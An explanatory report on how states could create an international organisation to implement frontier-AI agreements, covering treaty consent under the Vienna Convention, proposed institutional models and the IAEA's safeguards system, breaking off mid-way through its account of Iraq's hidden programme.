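# Creating an international organisation to implement AI agreements: prerequisites, structure and state consent

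## What an international organisation is and how states consent to it

An international organisation is a standing body that states set up, normally by treaty, with its own organs and a legal existence separate from its members. Examples include the World Health Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Governments, researchers and AI companies have proposed such a body to monitor or enforce commitments about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

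If states promise to tell one another about every very large training run (the long computation that produces a new model), someone has to receive the reports, check them against other evidence, which is called verification, and decide what happens when a report looks false. States can do this themselves or give the work to a permanent staff. A national regulator can enter a company's data centre because a legislature gave it authority over everyone in the country. There is no legislature above states, so an international agency usually has only the authority that states have agreed to give it, and only over the states that agreed. Even the United Nations Security Council, which can bind UN members that disagree with it, draws that power from a treaty they joined. Anyone designing an AI agency therefore has to ask what each state consented to, when it consented, and whether it can withdraw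 that consent.

### How a state binds itself

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), itself a treaty, sets out the rules for making treaties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever the document is called. A founding agreement, the text that creates an organisation, is therefore a treaty even if its title is "statute" or "charter", and the same rules apply to it unless the organisation has its own.

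A state usually joins a treaty in two steps. First, its representative signs the text. Later, after getting whatever approval its own law requires, often a vote in parliament, the state ratifies the treaty by issuing a formal document accepting it. Under Article 12, signature alone can bind a state, but only if the treaty gives it that effect or the states otherwise showed that they intended it to. A state that never signed can often join later by accession, which has the same effect as ratification. The documents go to a depositary, a state or organisation that keeps the original text, collects the ratifications and tells the states when enough have arrived for the treaty to take effect. Under Article 16, a state normally consents when it deposits its document, not when its parliament votes or its representative signs.

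Signing a treaty without ratifying it still creates a limited duty. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. For example, a state that has only signed a reporting treaty does not have to submit reports. At most, it must not do anything that would make the reporting pointless, and what that covers is open to dispute.

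A treaty starts to bind when it enters into force. Drafters usually set a condition for this, such as a number of ratifications. If they don't, Article 24 of the Vienna Convention requires the consent of every state that negotiated the text, so any one of them can block the treaty by doing nothing. Under Article 25, states can agree to apply all or part of a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. The Vienna Convention itself needed 35 ratifications or accessions and took more than ten years to enter into force, from May 1969 to January 1980.

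A state that has consented to a treaty becomes a party once the treaty is in force for it, and all other states are non-parties. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a non-party without its consent. A non-party takes on an obligation only if it expressly accepts it in writing (Article 35), but it is presumed to assent to a right until it indicates otherwise (Article 36). The parties to an AI agreement could therefore offer non-parties access to shared safety research without written acceptance, but could not require reports from them without it. Article 34 does not forbid the parties from pressuring other states to join, for example by selling advanced chips only to one another. However, under Article 52, a treaty is void if a state obtains it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter.

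The United Nations counts 119 parties to the Convention, well short of every country. The International Trade Centre's guide, LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, describes the text as a codification of binding customary law, meaning rules that states in general already follow as law. If so, the rules also apply to states that have not joined the Convention. This description is broadly right, but the Convention's preamble speaks of "codification and progressive development", so its drafters thought some of the rules were new.

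### Organisations and looser arrangements

Only some treaties create international organisations, and lawyers do not fully agree on what counts as one. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, gave the standard definition in its *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations* (2011). An organisation must be established by a treaty or another instrument under international law, and it must have its own international legal personality. This means it can hold rights and duties in its own name, for example to sign an agreement or bring a claim. Its members are mostly states, but other entities can belong.

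In 2023 a committee of the Commission added a further element: at least one organ that can express a will distinct from that of the members. Committee members disagreed about the addition, according to Paparinskis (2023), in *Settlement of international disputes to which international organizations are parties*. Some thought legal personality was the decisive element and found the words "distinct" and "will" unclear. Others thought the text had to mention a distinct will because personality follows from having one. The committee included both. August Reinisch, who drafts the Commission's work on this topic, had warned in a 2023 report for the United Nations that no generally accepted definition exists, and that the elements are best read as typical features, some doubtful in borderline cases. The draft guidelines still contained a definition at the end of the committee's first reading in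 May 2026, according to Fife (2026), in *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties*.

For an AI agreement, the disputed element, a will separate from that of the members, is a useful practical test of whether the body can do something that one of its members dislikes. If every act needs every member's approval, the body has little will of its own, even if it has a staff.

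States that do not want a full organisation can choose a looser arrangement. A conference of the parties is a regular meeting at which a treaty's parties take decisions under it, such as the yearly UN climate conference. It may have a secretariat, a permanent staff that prepares the meetings, and can be hard to distinguish from an organisation. An informal club, such as the G7 group of large economies, has no founding treaty. Its announcements do not bind its members, so they can move quickly but can also ignore those announcements later.

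States can also write a binding treaty and verify it themselves. Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union each sent inspectors to the other's sites. This works well enough with two parties. With ten, each state would have to inspect nine others, making ninety pairings of inspector and host, whereas a common agency would have only ten hosts to visit. An agency also saves smaller states the cost of finding their own AI specialists, and saves all states the discomfort of admitting a rival's officials to a data centre. However, the states must agree on what the agency may do.

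### Where an organisation's powers come from

Lawyers start their analysis of this subject with two advisory opinions of the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court. In an advisory opinion, the court answers a legal question from an international body rather than deciding a case between states.

In December 1948, after some of its agents were harmed on duty, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN itself could bring a claim against the state responsible. The UN Charter did not settle the point. In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the Court noted that the members had given the UN organs and special tasks, promised to assist it, and granted it privileges on their territory. The UN also could not do its work if fifty-eight foreign ministries had to act together every time it had a claim. All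 this made sense only if the UN could hold rights of its own, so the Court concluded that it was an international person. The Court added that this did not make the UN a state, still less "a super-State".

The Charter does not expressly allow the UN to claim compensation on behalf of an injured agent. The judges still found that it could, because an organisation also has powers that its founding agreement does not mention but that are essential to its duties. Lawyers call these implied powers. The judges reasoned that the UN sends people to dangerous places and that these people must be able to work without relying on their own governments for protection, so the UN must be able to claim for them. The Court was unanimous that the UN could claim for damage to itself, but split eleven to four on whether it could claim for damage to the victim.

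The Court also considered whether a state outside the UN could answer a claim by saying that it had never recognised the organisation. It thought not, because fifty states, "representing the vast majority of the members of the international community", had the power to create a body whose legal personality even non-members must accept. It is unclear whether ten states could do the same for an AI agency, and the weight the Court put on numbers counts against it. Even if they could, legal personality would not itself give the agency authority over non-members. A non-member might have to accept that the agency exists and can bring a claim, without having to report to it.

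The Court set an outer limit on implied powers nearly fifty years later. In 1993 the assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO) asked it whether a state that used nuclear weapons would breach its obligations under international law, including the WHO's own constitution. The Court declined to answer, by eleven votes to three, according to the United Nations' summary, *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996*. A UN agency may ask the Court only legal questions that arise within the scope of its activities, and the judges held that this one did not.

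The International Court of Justice's reasoning in *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) bears directly on proposals to make an existing agency responsible for AI. The constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO) lists its functions in 22 subparagraphs. The Court accepted that these let the WHO deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons and prepare for them. But it reasoned that the WHO does not need to know whether the use of such weapons is lawful, because the injuries are the same either way. The WHO's assembly had argued that prevention is the only real treatment for nuclear war, and that prevention requires clarity about the law. The Court replied that the WHO could take only preventive steps within its listed functions. International organisations, unlike states, have no general competence. They have the powers that states gave them for a particular purpose,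 a rule the Court called the "principle of speciality".

The fact that a majority of the WHO's members had voted for the request did not bring it within the organisation's powers either, since a vote can follow every rule of procedure and still exceed those powers. Long practice that all the members accept can influence how a court reads a founding agreement, but a single resolution "adopted, not without opposition" did not amount to such practice.

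If an AI agency's founding agreement gives it the job of receiving reports but doesn't mention inspections, its director might cite the 1949 opinion and argue that reports are worthless unless someone can check them. A state reluctant to accept inspections would cite the 1996 opinion. The state probably has the stronger argument, because in 1949 the Court let an organisation protect its own staff, and sending inspectors into a state's data centres is far more intrusive. Founders who want the agency to carry out inspections should say so in the agreement.

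International organisations commonly enjoy immunity from national courts, so a company whose secrets leaked through an inspector might have nowhere to sue. According to Fife, the International Law Commission's new draft guidelines uphold that immunity but call on organisations to provide other ways of settling disputes with private parties. The guidelines are recommendations, so an AI agency would need a firmer rule of its own before many developers trusted it.

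### The four moments of consent

A state does not consent once and for all. The question comes up at four points in its dealings with an organisation:

1. Joining: does the state accept the founding agreement?
2. Being inspected: does it let the organisation's staff examine what it has promised to show them?
3. Accepting new rules: when the obligations change, does the change bind it?
4. Staying in: can it leave, and on what terms?

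A hypothetical example shows how they differ. Ten states negotiate a treaty that creates an agency for large training runs. Each party must report any run that uses more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps used to measure training compute) and must admit inspectors on request. The treaty enters into force once nine states have ratified it. Its drafters, short of time, include no rules on amendment or withdrawal.

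Suppose ten states sign a treaty creating an agency to inspect data centres. Nine ratify it, and it enters into force for them, but the tenth, Arden, never puts it to a vote in parliament. Until Arden makes clear that it will not join, it must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but it does not have to file reports or admit inspectors. If Arden has the largest data centres, the agency cannot inspect the sites that the other nine most wanted inspected. The nine could have made Arden's ratification a condition of entry into force, but Arden could then have blocked the treaty for all of them by not ratifying.

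Arden might offer to join for the reports but skip the inspections. Article 17 of the Vienna Convention allows a state to accept part of a treaty only if the treaty permits it or the other contracting states agree. Arden could instead attach a reservation, a statement that certain provisions will not apply to it. But if the treaty founds an organisation, Article 20 requires the organisation's competent organ to accept the reservation, unless the treaty says otherwise. Article 19 also bars any reservation that is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

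Suppose a state called Brenia ratifies the treaty. Two years later, the agency asks to visit one of its data centres and Brenia refuses, citing its law on trade secrets. Brenia is in breach, because under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a party cannot use its own law to justify breaking a treaty. But the agency has no police to force entry, so although Brenia consented to inspections when it ratified, the inspectors cannot enter until it also agrees to the visit.

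Article 60 gives the other parties remedies if the breach is material, which it is if inspection is essential to the treaty's purpose. The other eight can unanimously agree to suspend or end the treaty, either with Brenia alone or altogether. A party specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and Brenia. If the breach radically changes every party's position, any of the eight can suspend its own obligations. These remedies all weaken the treaty, and none would get inspectors into the data centre. They could also stop reporting, which would be a strange response to secrecy. Article 60 allows a treaty to set its own consequences for a breach, and an AI agreement would need to do so.

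Meanwhile, developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation, and some of these models fall below the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The agency's council votes, seven to two, to lower it to 10²⁵. The treaty gave the council no power to do this, so under the 1996 reasoning the vote has no legal effect. The parties have to amend the treaty, and under Article 40 an amendment does not bind a party that declines to join it. Seven accept the amendment and two decline, so the agency now administers two thresholds. A state that joins later is bound by the new text in its relations with the seven and, unless it says otherwise, by the old text in its relations with the two. This is close to unworkable for a technology that changes every few months. The drafters could have avoided it by putting a different rule in the founding agreement, such as tacit acceptance, under which a change binds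 every party that does not object by a deadline. States would still be consenting, but in advance, to a procedure whose results they could not yet know.

Calder, one of the two states that held out, decides to leave, which may be difficult. Where a treaty says nothing about withdrawal, Article 56 allows it only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and even then requires twelve months' notice. Calder could also plead a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62, but it would have to show that the parties did not foresee the change, that the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and that the change radically transforms the obligations Calder still has to perform. Rapid progress in AI would probably not qualify, because the ten states expected it when they wrote the treaty. A withdrawal clause would have settled the matter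 under Article 54, and some governments would not have ratified without one.

If the other parties let Calder withdraw, Article 70 frees it from future reporting but preserves the rights and obligations that arose while it was a party. Calder can therefore still face a claim over a run it hid in its last year as a party. Eight parties remain, one fewer than the treaty needed to enter into force, but under Article 55 that alone does not end the treaty. The agency continues to operate, and seven of the ten states that signed the treaty still let it do its job.

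## The kinds of body proposed for AI

Proposals for an AI agency range from a panel that publishes reports to a laboratory with the sole right to build the most capable models. A body with a larger role would require more commitments from states. Two early papers, both from 2023, surveyed the options. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Lewis Ho of the AI developer Google DeepMind and colleagues, described four bodies: a scientific commission, a standards organisation, a collaborative to spread access to AI, and a joint project on safety research. *International AI Institutions*, by Maas and Villalobos, reviewed 49 proposals and sorted them into seven institutional models.

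Most of these proposals draw on five functions: assessing the science, setting and certifying standards, monitoring and enforcing limits, sharing benefits and access, and developing advanced AI jointly. Some add emergency response, which the Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* includes among its building blocks. This would require states to tell one another about accidents quickly, even when doing so is embarrassing.

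### Science and standards

A scientific panel requires the least from states. They give it some money and nominate experts, and the panel can review published research without anyone's permission. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises research for governments but does not tell them what to do. Ho and colleagues proposed a Commission on Frontier AI along these lines, and the UN General Assembly has since created a scientific panel on AI.

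A scientific panel on AI would have difficulty getting evidence. Maas and Villalobos cite Roberts, who points out that almost two decades of international assessments preceded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who warn that researchers studying digital technology often cannot get the data. Much of the best evidence about a frontier model belongs to the company that built it. Unless the company shared it voluntarily, a panel would need states to agree to force disclosure. The same applies to the Global AI Observatory that Mulgan and colleagues proposed in 2023, which would keep a database of incidents and a register of crucial AI systems.

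States also agree easily to standards that aren't binding. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, issued a recommendation on AI in 2019 that all 38 members and eight other states back, and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics covers 193 countries. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) note in *What Does AI Success Look Like?* that neither is legally binding.

Certification would require states to give up more control. Under one proposal, modelled on aviation, an outside body would judge whether a country regulates AI properly, and other countries would restrict trade with those that fail. Governments would no longer judge their own regulation. Ho and colleagues proposed an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would set standards and help states apply them. They said only that it would "possibly" monitor compliance, which left open the question that causes most of the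 political difficulty.

### Monitoring and enforcing limits

To monitor a limit on training runs, an agency needs information that governments and companies guard closely, such as where the chips are and what they are used for. If members don't trust one another's reports, it also needs access for inspectors. The limit itself restricts what governments and companies can build. An agency like this therefore depends on all four moments of consent.

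Politicians who want such a body tend to cite nuclear treaties and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The European Parliament, for example, called for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation in a resolution that passed by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. The vote shows little more than sympathy for the idea, because the resolution was mainly about AI in the EU's own institutions and the Parliament does not negotiate treaties.

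States could accept monitoring without accepting enforcement. An agency might report what it finds and leave the response to its members, or it might order a halt or impose a penalty itself, which would require states to transfer much more authority to it. Inspections would also affect some states more than others. A country without large data centres gives up almost nothing by agreeing to have such sites inspected, so a large membership would be weak evidence that the agency could do its job.

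### Sharing benefits and access

A body that shares AI would attract recipients more easily than suppliers. Recipients give up little and have good reason to join, while the few states and companies with something to share must supply money, technology or both. Ho and colleagues proposed a Frontier AI Collaborative that would acquire AI systems and distribute them to underserved countries, but were unsure whether it could enable people there to benefit fully. A free model is of limited use without reliable electricity and trained staff. Suppliers would also worry about misuse, and supplier states might have to relax their export controls.

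An organisation could offer access to AI only to states that accept inspections, which would give countries without frontier developers a reason to consent. Maas and Villalobos raise the possibility of a dual mandate of this kind, to provide access and to inspect, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as the precedent.

### Developing advanced AI jointly

Under the most ambitious proposals, states would build AI together. Ho and colleagues suggested a modest version, an AI Safety Project in which researchers would work together on reducing risks. Its weak point is access to the newest models, most of which private companies own. A safety laboratory that cannot study them will always be behind.

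People who want something larger usually cite CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve European states signed its convention in 1953, and it entered into force the following year. The convention required seven ratifications, which had to include Switzerland, the host, and cover three-quarters of the contributions, so the organisation could not start without a site and most of its budget. Each member has one vote in the governing council and pays roughly according to its national income. Members gave up little besides money, since they kept their own laboratories and could build whatever accelerators they liked.

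CERN's convention also rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available. Neither rule transfers easily to AI. A collider has no obvious military use, but a general-purpose model has many, and publishing a dangerous model would make it available to anyone who wanted to misuse it. European states also pooled their money because none of them could easily afford the machines alone, whereas the largest AI companies already build their own data centres. A "CERN for AI" would therefore benefit middle-sized states without a frontier developer most, and the United States and China least.

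Intelsat, which ran a global system of communications satellites, is a better guide to what happens when one member is far ahead. Under its first agreements, from 1964, the United States took part through a company called Comsat, which managed the system and began with about 61 percent of the investment and votes. Other states accepted this partly because the arrangement was temporary. The permanent agreements, in force from 1973, tied each member's share to its use of the satellites and capped any single member's vote on the board. Members also agreed to consult Intelsat before setting up competing international systems, so they gave up a little freedom to build in addition to contributing money.

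*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) treats Intelsat, the international satellite network, as a promising precedent for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Under this model, a leading state could keep most of the control at the start and still bring in partners. But the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and backed a rival network, Intersputnik. That did no great harm, but a second AI laboratory racing against a joint project would defeat the project's purpose of making AI safer.

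*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a highly secure, safety-focused laboratory that would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Member states would support it collectively, share its benefits and enforce a moratorium on all other advanced AI development, while narrower AI systems would remain legal. The paper deliberately does not address whether this is politically feasible.

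Under MAGIC, states would have to pay for the laboratory, stop their own companies from competing with it, and presumably admit inspectors, because nobody would trust a worldwide moratorium without checks. The plan therefore also requires a monitoring agency, and states would have to consent to that as well as to the laboratory.

The obvious danger is that whoever controlled the laboratory would control the only model of its kind, and could use it against rivals or their own citizens. Supporters can answer that a handful of companies and governments may end up with similar power anyway, and that MAGIC would at least give other countries a vote. This is a fair answer, but competing developers limit one another, while a monopoly would be restrained only by its voting rules and its security. The voting rules would be hard to choose. One vote per state would give control to a majority that had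 contributed little, while votes in proportion to contributions would give it to the largest powers, whose dominance many of the other members would have joined to avoid.

Leading states might also refuse to join. A government that thinks it is ahead would be giving up its lead in exchange for a share. It might still agree if it thought the race was more dangerous than losing the lead, or if it expected to be overtaken, but better voting rules won't persuade a government that expects to win. If the leading states stayed out, the moratorium would bind only the states with the least AI development to halt.

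### A treaty without an organisation

States can also make binding promises about AI without creating a new body. In May 2024 the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted a text entitled *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law*. Commentators generally describe it as the first binding international treaty on AI. The organisation's members spent two years negotiating it with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. China did not take part.

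The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires parties to keep their public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, each party can apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures", and must declare which it has chosen. Norway and the EU chose the principles and Ukraine chose other measures, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's entry on the convention.

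The convention provides for a Conference of the Parties, supported by the Council of Europe's existing secretariat, but no inspectors. The Conference could recommend how to interpret the text, consider amendments and help to settle disputes. Each party would report to the Conference within two years of joining and periodically after that, and would appoint its own independent domestic body to oversee compliance. The parties must agree on the Conference's rules of procedure by consensus. Even if those rules let the Conference adopt a recommendation that one party disliked, that party could ignore the recommendation.

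Article 3 leaves out most of what an agreement on frontier AI would need to cover. A party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, though these must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exclusion would normally cover training an unreleased model. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions, including those for most private-sector activity, to limit the convention's effect.

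A party can leave the convention on little more than three months' notice, but any party can block an amendment, because amendments take effect only after every party has accepted them. A state outside the Council of Europe that did not help draft the text, such as China, can join only by invitation, once the convention is in force and all the parties agree.

The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. By 23 October 2026 it had 21 signatories and one ratification, the EU's, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) lists no further signatures or ratifications between 2 and 9 November. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately. Unless one does, the three must come from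 the 15 Council of Europe members outside the EU that have signed, such as the United Kingdom and Switzerland. Even if enough states ratified in December 2026, the convention would not enter into force until 1 April 2027.

The EU had an easy start because its AI Act already contained detailed rules. Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов'язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту* reports that the European Parliament approved the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian business article based on work by the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, suggests that the others have been slower partly because approval at home takes time and governments may fear that the Conference will gradually narrow their freedom to regulate while competitors accept no similar limits. Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning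 that it is binding in form but has so far mostly been a way for governments to signal support.

If governments are hesitating over a meeting that can only make recommendations, getting them to accept an agency with inspectors will be much harder. However, outsiders couldn't tell hesitation from ordinary parliamentary delay, and two years is not long for a treaty, given that the Vienna Convention took more than ten.

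### One central body or many

States that want several of these functions must decide whether to put them in one organisation or spread them across many. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws on the history of other international regimes to set out the arguments.

The first argument for a single body is that an organisation responsible for all of AI should have more influence over governments and rival organisations than a dozen small ones. This helps only if the organisation is well designed. Cihon and his co-authors thought that locking in a bad structure could be worse than having no central body.

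Centralisation should also save money. Every separate body has its own meetings and reports, and small states cannot send experts to all of them. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that only a few states participate actively and continuously in the most significant international work on AI governance. But cost explains only part of this, since groups such as the G7 choose their members and have never invited most states.

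If there is more than one body, states can also forum shop, which means taking an issue to whichever body suits them best. Forum shopping does not always weaken the rules, though. When rich countries moved negotiations on intellectual property from the UN's specialised agency into trade talks, they got the stricter rules they wanted.

However, central bodies are slow to create and hard to change, which is a serious fault when AI moves so fast. Tacit acceptance of new technical rules would reduce this problem. The trade-off between breadth and depth is harder to avoid, because strict rules deter states from joining and rules that every state can accept tend to be weak. With several bodies, a small group of states can adopt strict rules while a larger group adopts mild ones. Overlapping bodies may also learn to divide the work. Cihon and his co-authors expected fragmentation to last for the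 time being and wanted researchers to monitor whether the bodies learned to do this.

Later writers have mostly argued about what is realistic. *Global AI Governance* (Roberts, Hine, Taddeo and Floridi, 2024) favours strengthening existing institutions, because rivalry between states makes an ambitious new one unlikely. Maas and Villalobos warn that people who propose new bodies often underestimate how strongly states now lean towards extending the ones they have. They leave centralisation open, and mention a middle course in which one institution steers the work of many. Natorski's account of practice fits the sceptics' view of what states will accept, though it doesn't settle what would work. States have added AI to the agendas of existing organisations and created new forums alongside them, while keeping the decisions for themselves.

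Whether one international body is better than several probably depends on the function. Disagreement between two scientific panels can be useful, and companies can work with two sets of standards, though it is inconvenient. The case for a single body is strongest for monitoring, because two inspectorates that each had access to half of the world's large data centres and used different thresholds could not determine whether a global limit was being exceeded. Monitoring is also the function to which states are most reluctant to consent.

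## The International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that states do not turn civilian uranium and plutonium into weapons. It is the usual model for an AI inspectorate. In 2025 IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field and worked at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, according to News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). States built this system in stages over about fifty years, after a much more ambitious plan failed.

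### From the Baruch Plan to the statute

In June 1946, less than a year after the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining, and would license and inspect the rest. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which did not yet have a bomb, wanted the United States to destroy its weapons first and discuss inspection afterwards. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet support the plan went no further.

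*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of those that discuss the Baruch Plan treat it as a warning. Zaidi and Dafoe blame the plan's failure on growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The order of the steps supports this reading, because the Soviet Union would have had to stop work on a bomb while the United States still had bombs. However, Stalin had already ordered the building of a bomb, and he might have refused a fairer plan too.

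In December 1953, after the Soviet Union and Britain had both tested nuclear weapons, President Eisenhower proposed a much more limited plan to the UN General Assembly in his "Atoms for Peace" speech. Governments would give some of their nuclear material to an international agency, which would distribute it for use in electricity, medicine and farming. No country would have to disarm or open its weapons plants to inspection. The Soviet Union objected at first that the plan would spread the means of making bombs without limiting anyone's arsenal. The objection was reasonable because reactors produce plutonium, which can be used in bombs.

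The United States began drafting a statute anyway, with seven states that had nuclear technology or uranium: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, France, Portugal and South Africa. The Soviet Union then decided to join, as did Brazil, Czechoslovakia and India. The twelve states agreed on a draft in Washington in the spring of 1956. About eighty states debated it at UN headquarters that autumn and adopted the statute unanimously.

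The IAEA's statute needed 18 ratifications to take effect, including at least three from among Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The agency therefore could not start without some of the states that had the technology, but no single one of them could block it. The statute came into force on 29 July 1957, nine months after it opened for signature (United Nations, *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 1957).

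A preparatory commission did much of the work of setting up the agency before the statute entered into force. It could start on the day the statute opened for signature, because the annex that created it took effect then. Its members were the twelve states that had negotiated the draft and six others that the conference chose. They planned the agency's first budget, staff and headquarters, and could pay for this work with a loan from the UN.

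The leading states gave up very little under the statute. The United States gained customers for its reactors and some supervision of how those customers used them. The Soviet Union gained a permanent voice in an organisation that would otherwise have started without it, and did not have to admit inspectors. Poorer states gained a promise of material, equipment and training. India complained during the negotiations that only countries that needed help would be inspected, which was largely true under the statute.

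### The Conference, the Board and the Director General

All members meet once a year in the General Conference, where each has one vote. The Conference approves the budget, admits new members and elects part of the Board of Governors. On most other matters it can only make recommendations.

The Board runs the agency and has 35 seats. Each year the outgoing Board picks the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. It then adds the most advanced member from any of eight world regions that the ten do not cover. In practice this fills thirteen seats, and the General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms under regional quotas. A leading nuclear state can therefore count on a seat as long as it stays ahead. It has no veto, because the Board decides most questions by a simple majority and the budget by two-thirds. An AI agency could copy this formula to give the United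 States and China a permanent place without letting either block an inspection report.

The Board appoints the Director General for four years, with the Conference's approval, and can give him instructions. Governments may not instruct him or his staff. The staff may not reveal industrial secrets they learn at work, a rule that AI developers would want.

Amendments to the statute bind every member once two-thirds of the Conference has approved them and two-thirds of all members have ratified them. A member that objects can leave. This process keeps all members under the same rules, but it is slow. In 1999 the Conference approved an amendment to enlarge the Board to 43 seats, but too few members have ratified it for it to take effect.

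### How inspection became an obligation

The statute gives inspectors "access at all times to all places and data" and to anyone whose job involves the material under inspection. But these rights apply only to projects that the agency assists and to arrangements where the states concerned ask for safeguards, the agency's system of accounting, monitoring and inspection. A state could therefore join the agency and sit on its Board for decades without being inspected. Few states asked the agency for nuclear material, because the United States and other suppliers preferred to deal with their customers directly.

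Most states took on a real obligation only with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. It allowed the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) to keep their weapons for the time being. Every other party promised never to acquire any and to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material in peaceful use. In return, they got a right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons, although Israel does not confirm it.

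Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, argue that this treaty succeeded where the Baruch Plan failed because the superpowers could by then destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They doubt that the major powers will reach a broad agreement on AI until those powers have similar views of what they would gain from restraint.

The treaty alone does not get an inspector through the door. Each state must also negotiate a safeguards agreement with the agency, usually based on a standard text from the early 1970s. It then works roughly like this:

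1. The state sets up its own accounting system and declares all its nuclear material.
2. It gives the agency the design of each facility, so that inspectors know where material enters, leaves and could go missing.
3. Inspectors check the opening stock by counting, weighing and taking samples.
4. The state reports every later change. Inspectors return to check the records, and use cameras and seals to cover the time between visits.
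5. The agency compares the figures and reaches a conclusion about the state each year.

The comparison rests on a simple sum:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a fuel factory starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg, it should have 520 kg left. If inspectors find 517 kg, then 3 kg are unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen them, but they may also be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly wrong. Measurement error becomes a serious problem in large plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the measurements are uncertain by one percent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs. Inspectors therefore use cameras and seals as well as these calculations. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports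 that in 2025 the agency maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals.

To decide how much missing material matters, the agency uses a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which a state could make a first bomb. It also sets a "detection time", within which inspectors aim to notice that such an amount is missing. This is roughly how long the state would need to turn the material into a weapon.

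| Material | Significant quantity | Detection time |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Natural uranium contains less than one percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. The agency classes uranium as highly enriched at 20 percent or more, and a weapon normally uses about 90 percent. Some physicists think the significant quantities are too high, because a skilled designer could make a bomb with less. The agency now has about 250,000 significant quantities under safeguards, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk (2026).

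### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had a safeguards agreement. Inspectors visited its main nuclear research centre regularly in the 1980s and found the declared material in order. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council made it accept much more intrusive inspections, which uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had gone on in other buildings at the same research centre.

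The inspectors had followed normal safeguards practice by checking what Iraq declared, at the places where Iraq declared it. Safeguards agreements also allowed special inspections elsewhere, but the agency had little information about where to look.

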